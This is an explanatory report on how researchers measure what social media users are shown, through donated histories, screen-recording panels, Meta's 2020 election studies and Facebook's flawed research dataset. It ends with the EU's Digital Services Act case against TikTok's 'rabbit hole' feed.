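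Weighting by age, gender or hours of use can't remove this kind of error. Surveying both donors and non-donors, as Yang did, can help if the questions cover something close to the exposure being measured, because researchers can then weight by the answers. Newspaper readers who answer an appeal for TikTok data, like the *Post*'s volunteers, may be unusually interested in politics or in how TikTok affects them.

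### Finding rare exposures

Each donated history records what one user saw, so researchers can measure how unevenly exposure is spread across users. NORC, a research organisation in the United States, analysed donated data from TikTok, Facebook and Instagram and found that 10% of users saw about half of the gambling content. However, that group is large enough that a random panel of 1,100 users would include about 110 of them.

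Much rarer patterns may not turn up at all. Suppose that one user in 1,000 is in a stream dominated by videos about self-harm. Masood and colleagues cite an estimate that 82 million Americans used TikTok daily in 2025, so this would be about 82,000 people. The chance that a random panel of *n* people includes none of them is

(1 − 1/1,000)ⁿ

A panel of 1,100, about the number of people who sent their histories to the *Post*, would have a 0.33 chance of containing nobody in such a stream. The panel would need about 4,600 people to have a 99% chance of including at least one. Collecting more views from the same people doesn't help, because 14.8 million videos from 1,100 people still show only 1,100 people's feeds.

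One case would also be weak evidence of how common the problem is. If exactly one person in a random panel of 1,100 were in such a stream, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about one in 43,000 to one in 200.

At the donation rates in Yang's study and the first round of the German project, researchers would have to invite 70,000 to 80,000 TikTok users to get 4,600 donors. The calculation also assumes that people in harmful streams are as likely to donate as anyone else. If they were half as likely, a panel of 1,100 would miss them all 58% of the time instead of 33%.

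Researchers could instead look for affected people directly, for example through clinics, and ask for their histories. That would be a good way to learn what such a stream contains and how it developed, but not how many other people are in one. Zannettou's advertisements and the German panel were also limited to adults, so a stream that reached mainly 14-year-olds could have gone unnoticed however many people donated.

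## Volunteer panels that record the screen

Some volunteers let researchers record what appears on their screens, including items they scroll past. YouTube viewing histories and lists of visited web addresses include only what a person opened. With a screen recording, researchers can compare what a service showed someone with what the person chose.

On computers, researchers usually use a browser extension, a program that can read each page once it has loaded in the browser. The extension can copy a whole list of search results and record which link the person clicked, though it may also copy results the person never scrolled to. Browser extensions don't work in phone apps, so on phones researchers take screenshots or check the text on the screen every few seconds.

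### Citizen Browser

The Markup, an American news organisation that investigates technology, ran a panel of Facebook users called Citizen Browser and published data from December 2020 to June 2022. The Markup's *How We Built a Facebook Inspector* (2021) describes the method. Participants installed a desktop application instead of an extension and signed in to Facebook once. One to three times a day, the application opened Facebook's home page and its suggested groups and pages in the background, then saved the code and a screenshot.

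The application captured what Facebook offered a real account at a given moment, which the participant may never have seen. It did not track what participants did on Facebook. Someone who scrolled through Facebook on a phone for three hours and someone who didn't open it that day would each contribute one to three captures. The panel could therefore indicate what a typical feed contained, but not prevalence, which gives more weight to heavy users.

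The application sent each capture to The Markup's cloud storage, where software removed names, profile pictures, comments, private photos and other personal details. No person saw the originals, and the system deleted them after a month. The Markup kept the text of a post only if it came from an advertiser or a verified public page. The software also had to correct for Facebook's page code, which sometimes put invisible characters in the word "Sponsored" or wrongly labelled users' posts as advertisements.

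A survey company invited a nationally representative sample of American adults to join The Markup's panel for pay, but about 95% of them did not finish registering. Participants needed a Windows or Mac computer, the Chrome browser and an active Facebook account, and many people didn't trust the application. The panel stayed at around 1,000 people because The Markup replaced those who left. More than 3,500 people signed up in all, according to Digiday's *The Markup and Mozilla will track Facebook tracking its (opted-in) users*. Of the panel members in December 2020, 28% had voted for Donald Trump and 61% for Joe Biden, compared with 47% and 51% of all voters.

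### What Citizen Browser found

Facebook had promised the US Congress that it would stop recommending political groups around the 2020 election. The Markup found that 12 of the 100 groups Facebook recommended most to the panel that December were political. An unrepresentative panel is good enough for this finding, because even a few such recommendations would show that Facebook had not fully kept its promise. The panel is less reliable for estimating how many Americans received these recommendations, because it had too few Trump voters, and those it had received recommendations for partisan groups most often.

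In January 2021, The Markup reported that very few news stories about the attack on the US Capitol had reached both Trump and Biden voters on its panel. The small number of captures could explain part of this separation. Suppose a story appeared in the feeds of 1% of Trump voters. A random panel of 300 Trump voters would have a 95% chance of including at least one person who received it. But if the captures recorded the story for only one in ten of the people who received it, the chance of recording it at all would fall to 26%.

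The Markup's *Split Screen* (2021) let readers compare the Facebook feeds of Biden and Trump voters, women and men, or millennials and baby boomers. It ranked items by the difference between the percentages of each group that received them. Some of the top items will have been there by chance, because the largest of many differences tends to be an overestimate. The Markup warned readers not to conclude that Facebook had targeted an item at a particular group.

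### What people were offered and what they chose

Robertson and colleagues (2023) compared the news sites that appeared in people's Google results with the sites they visited around the 2018 and 2020 US elections. People visited more unreliable news, and more news that matched their politics, than Google had shown them. The team concluded that users' own choices were the main reason. Users also choose what to search for, so even the results partly reflect their interests.

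Quintana Mathé reports in *Building a shared infrastructure to study the internet* that the finding held up in a replication at Northeastern University, which had about three times as many participants and used data from May 2023 to April 2024. Because the university already had a panel, the replication took a few weeks, whereas the original study took years. It also found that unreliable sites made up three times as large a share of the news people reached from Facebook as of the news they reached from Google. This comparison covers only links that people followed, so it doesn't show how much unreliable news either service displayed.

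Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias* describes how researchers recruited 527 YouTube users in autumn 2020 and recorded their recommendations with a browser extension. Each person started from one of 25 videos and followed a fixed rule for 20 steps, such as always clicking the third recommendation, so users did not choose what to click during the experiment. The extension recorded 20 recommendations at each step, or up to about 211,000 in total. The design resembles the YouTube experiment with replayed histories, but the recommendations came from real people's accounts.

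Conservatives received slightly more conservative videos than liberals did, and recommendations for both groups drifted moderately to the right. Only 14 of the 527 users (2.7%) ended up in what the team called a rabbit hole, where the recommendations were narrow in range and further to the left or right than 95% of all recommendations in the study. If the participants had been a random sample of users, the 95% confidence interval would run from 1.6% to 4.4%. However, the cutoff is relative, so the same videos could count as extreme in one study and not in another. The participants also had to follow a clicking rule, so they couldn't close the page or search for something else as ordinary users can.

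Real accounts also let researchers measure reach. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, by Efstratiou and colleagues, analysed the feeds of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023, comparing each person's algorithmic and chronological feeds from the same time. In a subset of 376 people, split evenly between left-leaning and right-leaning users, Elon Musk's posts appeared in 94 chronological feeds and 179 algorithmic ones, so the algorithm raised his reach from 25% to 48%.

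Right-leaning accounts in general also gained more visibility from the algorithm, as they did in the tests on X. But the advantage disappeared once the team accounted for Musk's interactions with these accounts, their verification status and their posting style, including how agitating their posts were.

### Facebook and the Ad Observatory

Thousands of volunteers installed Ad Observer, a browser extension from New York University's Ad Observatory that copied the political advertisements Facebook showed them. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of the researchers behind the project.

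Clark (2021), in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People's Privacy*, gave Facebook's reasons. The company said the extension broke its rules against automated collection, evaded its detection systems and gathered data, including usernames and profile links, about people who had not agreed to take part. It had warned the researchers in summer 2020 and sent a formal letter that October. Facebook also said it was acting in line with the privacy programme required by an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency.

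According to Columbia Journalism Review, the researchers replied that they had taken care not to collect users' names, ID numbers or friend lists, and that the volunteers had installed the extension willingly. The browser maker Mozilla, which had reviewed the extension's code and consent process before recommending it, rejected Facebook's privacy claims in *Why Facebook's claims about the Ad Observer are wrong*. An article in Tech Policy Press argued that the people who had not consented were advertisers, whose ads were already public. The privacy dispute therefore depends largely on whether advertisers should have a say in whether researchers copy ads they paid to show the public.

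Facebook's argument from the FTC order was much weaker. According to ITPro's *FTC scolds Facebook for citing it in researcher ban*, the company soon clarified that the researchers had violated privacy terms it had created in response to the order, not the order itself. Samuel Levine, acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, still objected to the original statement, writing to Mark Zuckerberg that the order did not prevent exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

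Facebook had offered the researchers data on how advertisers targeted political ads before the 2020 election. A letter on the U.S. Senate website (2021) cited reports that this dataset covered only three months and excluded ads seen by fewer than 100 people. The dataset would therefore have been little use for studying ads aimed at very small groups.

The extension kept recording after Facebook suspended the researchers' accounts, because it runs in volunteers' browsers. The researchers told Fortune (2021) that it was still sending them data, and Mozilla's catalogue lists an update from November 2022. But the researchers lost access to Facebook's archive of political ads, which they needed to put the volunteers' data in context.

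Platforms have other ways to obstruct a panel. Facebook changed its code, which temporarily made it hard for Citizen Browser to collect data, and Barb paused its YouTube ratings because of a legal demand from Google. Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler write in *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) that the US Supreme Court narrowed the main anti-hacking law in 2021, but that it remains unclear how far companies can enforce their terms of service against researchers. Platforms can therefore make outside observation more expensive and less complete, but would struggle to end it while volunteers control their own browsers.

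### Screenshots every five seconds

The Human Screenome Project at Stanford University asks volunteers to install software on their phones that takes a screenshot every five seconds while the phone is in use, whatever app is open. The project had more than 600 participants by January 2020 (Stanford News, 2020). Stanford HAI's *What Your Phone Knows Could Help Scientists Understand Your Health* (2026) describes a new version that other researchers can use for free. This version works only on Android phones and needs approval from Google's app store.

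*Daily Affect Fluctuations in Phone Screen Content Predict Anxiety and Depressive Symptoms* (Kelly, Chi and colleagues, 2026) is the project's largest recent analysis. It covers 145 American adults who supplied 111 million screenshots over a year. The median participant supplied about 752,000, or almost three hours of phone use a day. Software scored how positive or negative each image was, and participants answered questions about depression and anxiety every two weeks.

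When a person's screen was more negative than usual, they tended to report slightly more depressive symptoms at the next survey. People whose screens were more negative on average than other people's were not more depressed. The study can't show whether the content affected people's mood or their mood affected what they looked at.

Lasting differences between people accounted for only 43% of the variation in how positive or negative a day's screen content was, so a single day's recording is a poor guide to what someone usually sees. If each day varied independently, averaging over a week would raise that share to about 84%.

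Screenshots taken at regular intervals measure viewing time better than they measure exposures. *ScreenTK* (2024) points out that a five-second interval can miss much of what happens in between. At that interval, an item on screen for one second has a one-in-five chance of appearing in a screenshot. Suppose someone watches nine harmless videos for 20 seconds each and swipes past a harmful one after a second. The harmful video is 10% of the exposures but only 0.6% of the viewing time, and the share of screenshots that show it estimates its share of viewing time.

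People cannot label 111 million screenshots by hand, so software has to do it. In a validation study using screenshots from the same project, the software's positivity scores agreed only modestly with people's judgements (0.40 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The software analyses faces, objects and scenes, so it may misjudge a screen full of text.

### Checking for words on the phone itself

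Aridor, Dekel and colleagues (2026), in *Digital News Consumption*, used data from Screenlake, a company whose software runs inside a popular Android app. With users' permission, the software checks the screen for chosen words every three seconds. The check happens on the phone, which sends no screenshots, only the word, the time and the app it appeared in. The team received records from several thousand Americans for more than 500 terms connected with the 2024 US election, such as "ballot" and "Kamala Harris".

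From 1 September to the day before the election, the median person had an election term on screen for about 21 seconds a day, out of five and a half hours of phone use. When the team asked 223 researchers and forecasters to guess the figure, the median guess was 45 minutes. News apps accounted for less than 1% of the average person's exposure. Daily exposure ranged from about two seconds at the 10th percentile to 114 seconds at the 90th.

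These figures cover many apps on the same phone, which no single platform's records can do. But they measure how long election words were visible, which may be much less time than people spent on election content. Someone could watch a two-minute video about Trump that never shows his name in writing. The software reads captions and image descriptions, but it reads transcripts of speech only in some apps. It found at least one election term in about 98% of election articles from the *New York Times* and Fox News, but articles contain far more text than most TikTok videos.

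The method also can't include iPhones, because Apple doesn't give outside developers this kind of access. That limits phone panels to the roughly 40% of Americans who use Android. The companies that make phone operating systems therefore have more power to end this kind of outside observation than Facebook had over Ad Observer.

### The National Internet Observatory

Northeastern's National Internet Observatory is an attempt to build one panel that many research teams can share. It began with a $15.7 million grant from the US National Science Foundation and a plan for tens of thousands of volunteers, according to Stening's *David Lazer Discusses National Internet Observatory Project*. The observatory's *For Researchers* says that about 10,000 people have taken part since November 2022 and 2,000 to 3,000 are currently active.

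Participants in the National Internet Observatory install a browser extension or a phone app. The extension saves copies of pages from services such as Google, YouTube, Amazon and X. The phone app records which apps people use and some of the content. Outside academics can apply to analyse the browsing and search data on Northeastern's computers. The Observatory plans to add data on social media and phone apps. Its *Approved Projects* lists studies by several universities, including one on how often chatbot users go on to visit other websites.

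The Observatory pays its participants but still has difficulty keeping them. Quintana Mathé puts the average loss at about 21% a month, which would leave about 6% of a group of recruits after a year. The Observatory can replace the people who leave, but it will have few long records of how any one person's feed changed.

### Other people's posts

A recording of someone's Facebook feed contains posts by friends who never agreed to take part. Citizen Browser removed the friends' details automatically, but only after the recording had left the participant's computer. Their privacy therefore depended on The Markup's security, which an outside firm had audited.

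Removing the details on the device is safer. *Market or Markets* (2024), a study of Google Search, includes the consent form for a 2020 browser extension that stripped identifying information from web pages before any data left the browser. Screenlake's software goes further by never sending the content. But researchers then can't go back and look for something new. If a false rumour spread under a name that wasn't on the list of words, researchers can't tell from Screenlake's records who saw it.

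Volunteers can also remove private material themselves. Stanford's app has a pause button. *Addressing Commercial Health determinants* describes a planned study of advertising in which participants are asked to stop recording during private conversations and can edit or delete recordings before uploading them. This protects friends who send private messages, but people may also cut out whatever embarrasses them, such as gambling or pornography.

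All these safeguards remove some of what the person saw. Citizen Browser didn't keep the text of friends' posts, so it would have missed a false claim that a friend typed out without linking to an article. That loss is acceptable when studying news and advertising, but the deleted material may be what researchers need to study bullying or encouragement of self-harm.

### Behaviour under observation

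People may avoid some content when they know their screen is being recorded. The recommender system would then learn from this behaviour and change their feed. Citizen Browser's automatic captures don't solve this problem, because they come from an account the participant still uses.

Limited evidence suggests that most people don't change their screen use when it is logged. In *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity*, an app logged which apps 495 American teenagers, with an average age of 14, used on their phones for three weeks. Most of those surveyed afterwards said it had not changed their screen use. But people may not notice or admit to such changes, and teenagers might be more careful if the software recorded images of their screens instead of app names.

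A better test would compare people's behaviour before and after they joined a panel. The extension described in *Market or Markets* collected browsing records from the year before installation, which would allow this comparison for the websites people visit. Donated TikTok histories could allow it for videos.

### People who refuse

Recording a screen is more intrusive than most surveys, and the same groups were underrepresented in both Citizen Browser and the Observatory.

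| Group | Citizen Browser panel | US figure used by The Markup | Observatory panel | US figure used by the Observatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No education beyond high school | 16% | 38% | 17% | 38% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 6% | 16% | 7% | 19% |
| Aged 65 or over | 13% | 16% | 7% | 22% |

Both panels also leaned left, and many of the Observatory's participants take surveys professionally. As with donated viewing histories, weighting can correct these proportions but not every difference between volunteers and other people. For example, people who distrust researchers may well follow different pages from those who trust them.

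Recruiting people through an app they already want avoids some of this problem. Most participants in the study by Aridor and colleagues had installed the app to manage their screen time. The team found that people who use such apps are, if anything, slightly more interested in politics than others, so recruiting them is unlikely to explain the low exposure to election content. The panel would be less suitable for studying compulsive scrolling, since people who try to limit their screen time may be unusually prone to it.

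Even when heavily exposed people join, privacy rules can limit what researchers publish about them. The Observatory requires every published result to draw on at least 30 participants. A researcher could report that 14 of 527 people ended up in a rabbit hole, but could not publish a separate analysis of those 14.

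## Facebook's own records of what users saw in 2020

Volunteer panels cover a few thousand people at a time, but Facebook's servers log every post they deliver to every user. During the 2020 US presidential election, 17 academics worked with researchers at Meta to analyse these records and run experiments on the feeds of consenting users. Their studies probably come closer than any other published research to describing what a country's population saw on a social network, but Meta's employees kept control of the raw data.

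### What users could see, saw and engaged with

*Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (2023), by Sandra González-Bailón, David Lazer and colleagues, traced political news across 208 million American adults. These were the active users whose political leaning Meta's software could estimate, roughly nine-tenths of the about 231 million people in the country who used Facebook each month.

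*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) describes how researchers followed about 640,000 links to political news on 35,000 websites from September 2020 to the start of February 2021. For each link, they counted the potential audience (everyone who could have seen it in their feed), the exposed audience (everyone who did see it) and the engaged audience (everyone who clicked on, liked, shared or commented on it). Outside methods can't measure the potential audience, because they don't record the posts that the recommender system left out.

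The team then measured how far liberals and conservatives saw different news:

Segregation = average conservative share of the audience for what conservatives saw − average conservative share of the audience for what liberals saw

The result is 0 if every link has the same mix of viewers and 1 if the two sides never see the same link. When the team grouped links by website, segregation in the exposed audience was about 0.35. That could mean, for example, that the typical link a conservative saw had a 70% conservative audience, and the typical link a liberal saw had a 35% conservative one.

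Links shared by Pages and groups had more segregated audiences than links shared by friends. Many more websites had an almost entirely conservative audience than an almost entirely liberal one, and most sources of misinformation were popular mainly with conservatives.

Posts with links to political news made up 3.9% of what users saw, so these results describe a small part of the feed. They also exclude links shared 100 times or fewer.

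### Whether Facebook's ranking separated the two sides

Segregation by website was higher in the exposed audience than in the potential audience, and the team concluded that Facebook's ranking had contributed. Solomon Messing, a former Facebook researcher, disputed this in a letter to *Science*, which published the letter and the team's reply together under the title *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023).

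He objected that grouping links by website hides differences between stories. Suppose a website publishes two stories, one seen only by 100 conservatives and the other only by 100 liberals. Segregation is 1 if researchers analyse the stories separately and 0 if they analyse the website as a whole. When the team analysed individual links, segregation was higher at every stage, but ranking made no meaningful difference to the total.

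González-Bailón and Lazer replied that this total concealed opposite effects. Ranking increased segregation among links posted by users and Pages but reduced it among links posted in groups. In *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (2023), his longer account of the dispute, Messing accepts that the difference is "on average zero" only when groups are included. The evidence therefore doesn't support a general claim that ranking increased segregation overall in 2020, though it may have done so for some kinds of post. Neither side's figures measure the effect of Facebook's recommendations of friends, Pages and groups, which helped determine the potential audience.

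### How many users mostly saw their own side

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) used the same logs to measure what share of each person's feed came from friends, Pages and groups with similar politics. The median user got 50.4% of their feed from these sources and 14.7% from sources on the opposing side. The rest came from sources in the middle.

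| Share of feed from like-minded sources | Share of US adult users |
|---|---|
| Up to 25% | 23.1% |
| 25–50% | 25.6% |
| 50–75% | 30.6% |
| More than 75% | 20.6% |

Published prevalence figures don't show this kind of distribution, and small panels can estimate it only roughly. The users in the bottom row are a minority, but they number more than 40 million.

By this definition, like-minded content includes non-political posts, such as a conservative friend's holiday photographs in a conservative user's feed. Political posts made up 6.9% of the median user's feed, and news made up 6.7%.

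The project's papers also used different definitions. Meta's software scored each user from 0 (left) to 1 (right). Nyhan and colleagues split users into liberals and conservatives at 0.5, while González-Bailón's team counted only users at or below 0.35 as liberal and only those at or above 0.65 as conservative. In *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?*, Munger objects that the papers defined "echo chamber" inconsistently, which makes their results harder to combine.

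### Replacing the ranked feed with a chronological one

Andrew Guess and colleagues tested the effect of feed ranking in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023). About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton's public policy school (Princeton SPIA, 2023). The team randomly assigned them either to keep the usual ranked feed or to see the newest posts first. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, and participants answered surveys before and after the election.

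The chronological feed changed what people saw on Facebook.

| Content | Ranked feed | Chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| From like-minded sources | 53.7% | 48.1% |
| From opposing sources | 20.7% | 18.7% |
| From sources in the middle | about 26% | about 33% |
| From untrustworthy sources | — | Share higher by more than two-thirds |
| Uncivil | — | Share lower by almost half |

UT Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (2023) reports that the chronological feed contained more political content. People with this feed spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram, and some used TikTok and YouTube more. But the team found no significant difference between the two groups in polarisation, knowledge of the election or turnout.

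Even a company with complete logs needs volunteers for an experiment like this. Facebook showed invitations to 14.6 million people, and only 1.3% agreed to join the project's experiments. In a related test that removed reshared posts, participants with unchanged feeds spent 73% more time on Facebook than the average monthly user. The researchers weighted the survey results so that the sample would resemble the wider population.

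### Why attitudes barely moved

A large percentage change in exposure can amount to only a few political posts a day. Nyhan and colleagues ran a second experiment with 23,377 people, in which Facebook moved posts from like-minded sources down the feeds of half the participants. For that half, these posts fell from 53.7% of the feed to 36.2%, or from 143 to 92 views on a typical day. If about 7% of the missing posts were political, they saw three or four fewer like-minded political posts a day.

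The share of posts from sources that repeatedly spread misinformation fell by more than a quarter, from 0.76% to 0.55%, but this was only 0.62 fewer posts a day.

Participants also partly offset the change by engaging more often with the like-minded posts they still saw. Most people get information from television, conversation and other websites too, which Facebook's ranking doesn't control. Participants in the chronological group still saw posts by friends whose own feeds were ranked, so the experiment didn't entirely remove the influence of ranking.

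The second experiment was precise enough to rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations on its eight main measures of attitudes, or three points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25. Smaller effects are still possible and could build up over several elections.

Stronger interventions also had little effect. One of the project's experiments paid people $150 to stay off Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the election. Neither leaving Facebook nor leaving Instagram significantly changed polarisation, though leaving Facebook slightly reduced knowledge of recent news, by 0.098 standard deviations. *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026) reports another of the project's experiments, which removed political advertisements from the feeds of 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users, also for six weeks. Most presidential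 advertisements had been aimed at each party's own supporters, which left less scope for changing minds.

All these tests removed something that people had already used for years. If a ranked feed had influenced their views by 2020, three months without it might not undo that influence. Philine Widmer of the Paris School of Economics and colleagues suspected this when they designed an experiment on X without the company's involvement. Their result, reported in PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*, differs from Meta's, but X is a more political service, so both results could be right. The 2020 experiments are good evidence that a few months of different ranking had little effect on political attitudes during a heated campaign, but they can't measure the effect of having used Facebook since 2010.

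### Who controlled the research

Facebook (2020) promised that the researchers would register their plans in advance and publish in open-access journals. It invited Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, to observe and comment publicly on the process. Wagner attended 350 online meetings, interviewed 41 people and read drafts, emails and the agreements that governed the project.

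Nyhan and colleagues report that the lead academic authors had the final say on each paper's analysis plan and text, and that Meta could not block a paper over its findings. The academics took no money from Meta. Registering the plan before seeing the data also made it harder for anyone to drop an unwelcome result.

Meta paid for the research and held the data. Wagner told Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, that the academics could check code and watch analyses on a shared screen, but could not work on individual users' raw data themselves. Meta could also refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds. It did not let the academics design new kinds of feed, so they could test removing existing features but not a possible improvement.

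Wagner described how this could limit what the academics learned. One team asked for data on who was connected to whom, and Meta's researchers said no. After *Science* accepted the paper, a Meta researcher told the team that providing such data would have been possible and that another team was already using some. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was a misunderstanding or a reluctance to volunteer information. Former employees had told him that Meta's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully but were unlikely to mention anything the academics hadn't asked about.

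Meta also influenced the order of publication. Its researchers recommended finishing the feed experiments first, and told Wagner that these papers were the least likely to find large effects. Experiments were quicker to analyse, which was a practical reason to start with them. But the early headlines largely cleared Facebook, and Nick Clegg, a senior Meta executive, said the findings added to evidence that its platforms alone do not cause harmful polarisation. Wagner and *Science* thought he had claimed more than the papers showed.

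Wagner judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy but called the arrangement "independence by permission". He did not recommend it as a model because the next company could withhold permission. Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram* recounts that the founders of Social Science One, an earlier data-sharing scheme, recommended the project's two academic leaders to Meta, and that these leaders recruited other members of that scheme.

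### Emergency changes during the experiment

The results of an experiment that compares a ranked feed with a chronological one depend on how the ranked feed worked at the time. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes around the election, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud. These changes overlapped with the experiment by Guess and colleagues, who did not report them.

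Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Facebook dataset to examine views of more than a thousand news sources. The share of news views that went to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% from 3 November 2020 to early March 2021. They argue that the emergency measures could explain a considerable part of the ranked feed's advantage over the chronological one.

Some arithmetic gives an idea of how much. The ranked feed had 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed. Suppose the shares were 5.9% and 10%. If the emergency changes had reduced the ranked feed's share by 24% throughout, it would otherwise have been

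5.9% ÷ 0.76 = 7.8%

and the usual ranking would have reduced untrustworthy content by about 22% instead of 41%.

The real correction may be smaller, because the experiment had been running for 40 days before the drop began, or larger, because a surge in false election stories could have hidden part of the changes' effect. Bagchi and colleagues' 24% is only a rough guide, because they compared periods before and after the election, when the news was changing, and defined untrustworthy sources differently from Guess's team. Comparing the two randomly assigned groups before 3 November, and again after it, would be a better test.

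The project's later work suggests that the emergency measures mattered. González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024), in *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*, reconstructed how posts spread through resharing. As Iyer reports, views of the most widely shared misinformation fell almost to zero in the two weeks before the election, around the time Meta was introducing the measures.

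Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. *Science* went further in an editorial published with the criticism and said the emergency measures may have influenced the paper's conclusions, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. The experiment still shows how the two feeds differed in late 2020, but it is much weaker evidence of how Facebook's ranking treats misinformation in an ordinary month.

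Neither random assignment nor registering a plan in advance can solve this problem, because the company can change the ranked feed without telling the academics. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company could even improve its feed while it knows researchers are studying it, and they want platforms to disclose major algorithm changes. There is still no public record of the exact timing or effects of most of the 63 changes.

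### Social Science One and deliberate noise

Bagchi's team could check the experiment because Facebook had already released data through Social Science One. The dataset covered links that users had publicly shared at least 100 times since January 2017. For each link, it gave the number of views, clicks, shares and reactions, broken down by country, age and gender, and also by political leaning in the United States. Like a public view counter, the dataset couldn't show whether ten views came from one user or ten.

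To protect users, Facebook applied differential privacy, a method of adding random noise so that published figures reveal very little about any one person. In its simplest form, the method guarantees that

probability of a result with a person's data ≤ *e*^ε × probability of the same result without it

and that the same limit holds in the other direction. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives more privacy and requires more noise. If ε is 0.1, including a person's data can make any published result at most about 10.5% more likely.

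Suppose a service publishes how many people in each group saw a link. Adding or removing one person changes a group's count by at most one, so the same amount of noise protects people in large and small groups. In an invented example with ε at 0.1 and a standard type of noise, 95% of published counts would be within 30 of the true count.

| People who saw the link | Likely published count | Error as a share of the true count |
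|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 99,970 to 100,030 | up to 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 970 to 1,030 | up to 3% |
| 20 | −10 to 50 | up to 150% |

The noise barely changes the first count but makes the last one useless. If the 20 people were teenagers in a small region who had seen a post about self-harm, a researcher couldn't tell whether the published figure reflected real exposure or only noise.

Combining small groups reduces the percentage error, but the total is still less accurate than a single count of the same people. If a researcher adds up 100 groups of 20 people, the true total is 2,000, but the noise from all 100 groups leaves a likely error of about 280, or 14%. A single noisy count of 2,000 people would be within 1.5%. The table also protects each person in only one count. Someone who saw 1,000 links would appear in 1,000 counts, and protecting them equally well across all of these would take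 much more noise.

Messing was Social Science One's technical lead at Facebook from 2018 to 2020. He writes that Social Science One's model, and differential privacy in particular, proved unsuitable for ground-breaking research. He therefore argued for the kind of collaboration that Meta later used for the election studies, in which Meta employees analysed data that outsiders couldn't see.

### Half of American users were missing

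Besides the deliberate noise, the dataset contained a serious mistake. The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (September 2021) reported that the US figures covered only about half of Facebook's US users, because Facebook had left out everyone whose political leaning it couldn't detect. Researchers had been using the data for about two years.

Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino found the problem by comparing the dataset with a report on top posts that Facebook had published that August, according to ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data*. Facebook apologised and blamed a technical error. Engadget reported that Facebook told researchers the figures for other countries were accurate.

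The missing half of users were less interested in politics than the rest, so their absence distorted percentages as well as totals. If they had been missing at random, most percentages would have been about right. In an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) repeated an earlier analysis with the corrected data and compared the results with records from a Nielsen panel. The figures are shares of clicks on links from Facebook in December 2018.

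| Data | Fake news | Other news | Not news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook data before correction | 10% | 38% | 52% |
| Facebook data after correction | 7% | 36% | 57% |
| Nielsen panel, only links in Facebook's dataset | 7% | 39% | 55% |
| Nielsen panel, all links | 2.5% | 24% | 74% |

The mistake made Facebook look worse than it was, so it is unlikely to have been an attempt to flatter the company. Correcting it reduced the fake-news share by three percentage points. The rule that excluded links with fewer than 100 public shares distorted the figure more. It raised the figure from 2.5% to 7%, because people are more likely to share fake news publicly than other links with similar numbers of views. Facebook had told researchers about this rule, but anyone who treated the dataset as a complete record of Facebook would still have overstated fake news almost threefold.

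The election study of 208 million users had a similar cutoff, so it may also overrepresent widely shared misinformation in political news. The cutoff would affect its other figures less if links with few shares attracted about the same mix of liberals and conservatives as widely shared ones, but only Meta could check this.

Giglietto's comparison worked because Facebook had published two sets of figures that should have agreed. If the logs had missed some views, both sets might have been wrong in the same way. The Nielsen panel provided a more independent check because its records came from people's own devices. Once Allen and colleagues restricted the panel to the links in Facebook's dataset, its estimate of fake news matched the corrected figure of 7%. A panel can reveal an error that affects half a country's users, but it can't check every number this way, especially for rare content or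 small groups.

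## The European Union's TikTok case and its right to data

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, accused TikTok of failing to assess and limit the "rabbit hole effect" of its For You feed. It made the accusation under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which also gives regulators and approved researchers a right to data. The academics who studied Facebook in 2020 needed the company's permission, but the Commission can demand internal records and fine a company that withholds them.

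### The accusation against TikTok

The DSA's strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which now include ChatGPT. Every year, these services must assess the "systemic risks" they create, including risks to minors and to people's mental and physical wellbeing (Article 34). They must also take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks (Article 35).

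The Commission has preliminarily found that TikTok breached both articles. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* gives sadness, isolation and body image as examples of subjects that can harm people when repeated endlessly. According to the Commission, as quoted by Cunningham (2026) in *EU charges TikTok over leading users into harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, when someone repeatedly watches or likes videos about weight loss, for instance, the recommender system treats this as a sign of interest and recommends more.

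TikTok already tries to vary the feed and lets users mark videos "Not interested". Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) reports that the Commission considers these measures ineffective, partly because the system gives more weight to viewing time than to a user's request to see less of something. Martin's *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (2026) reports that officials also told journalists that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that the "Not interested" button stops working after a while.

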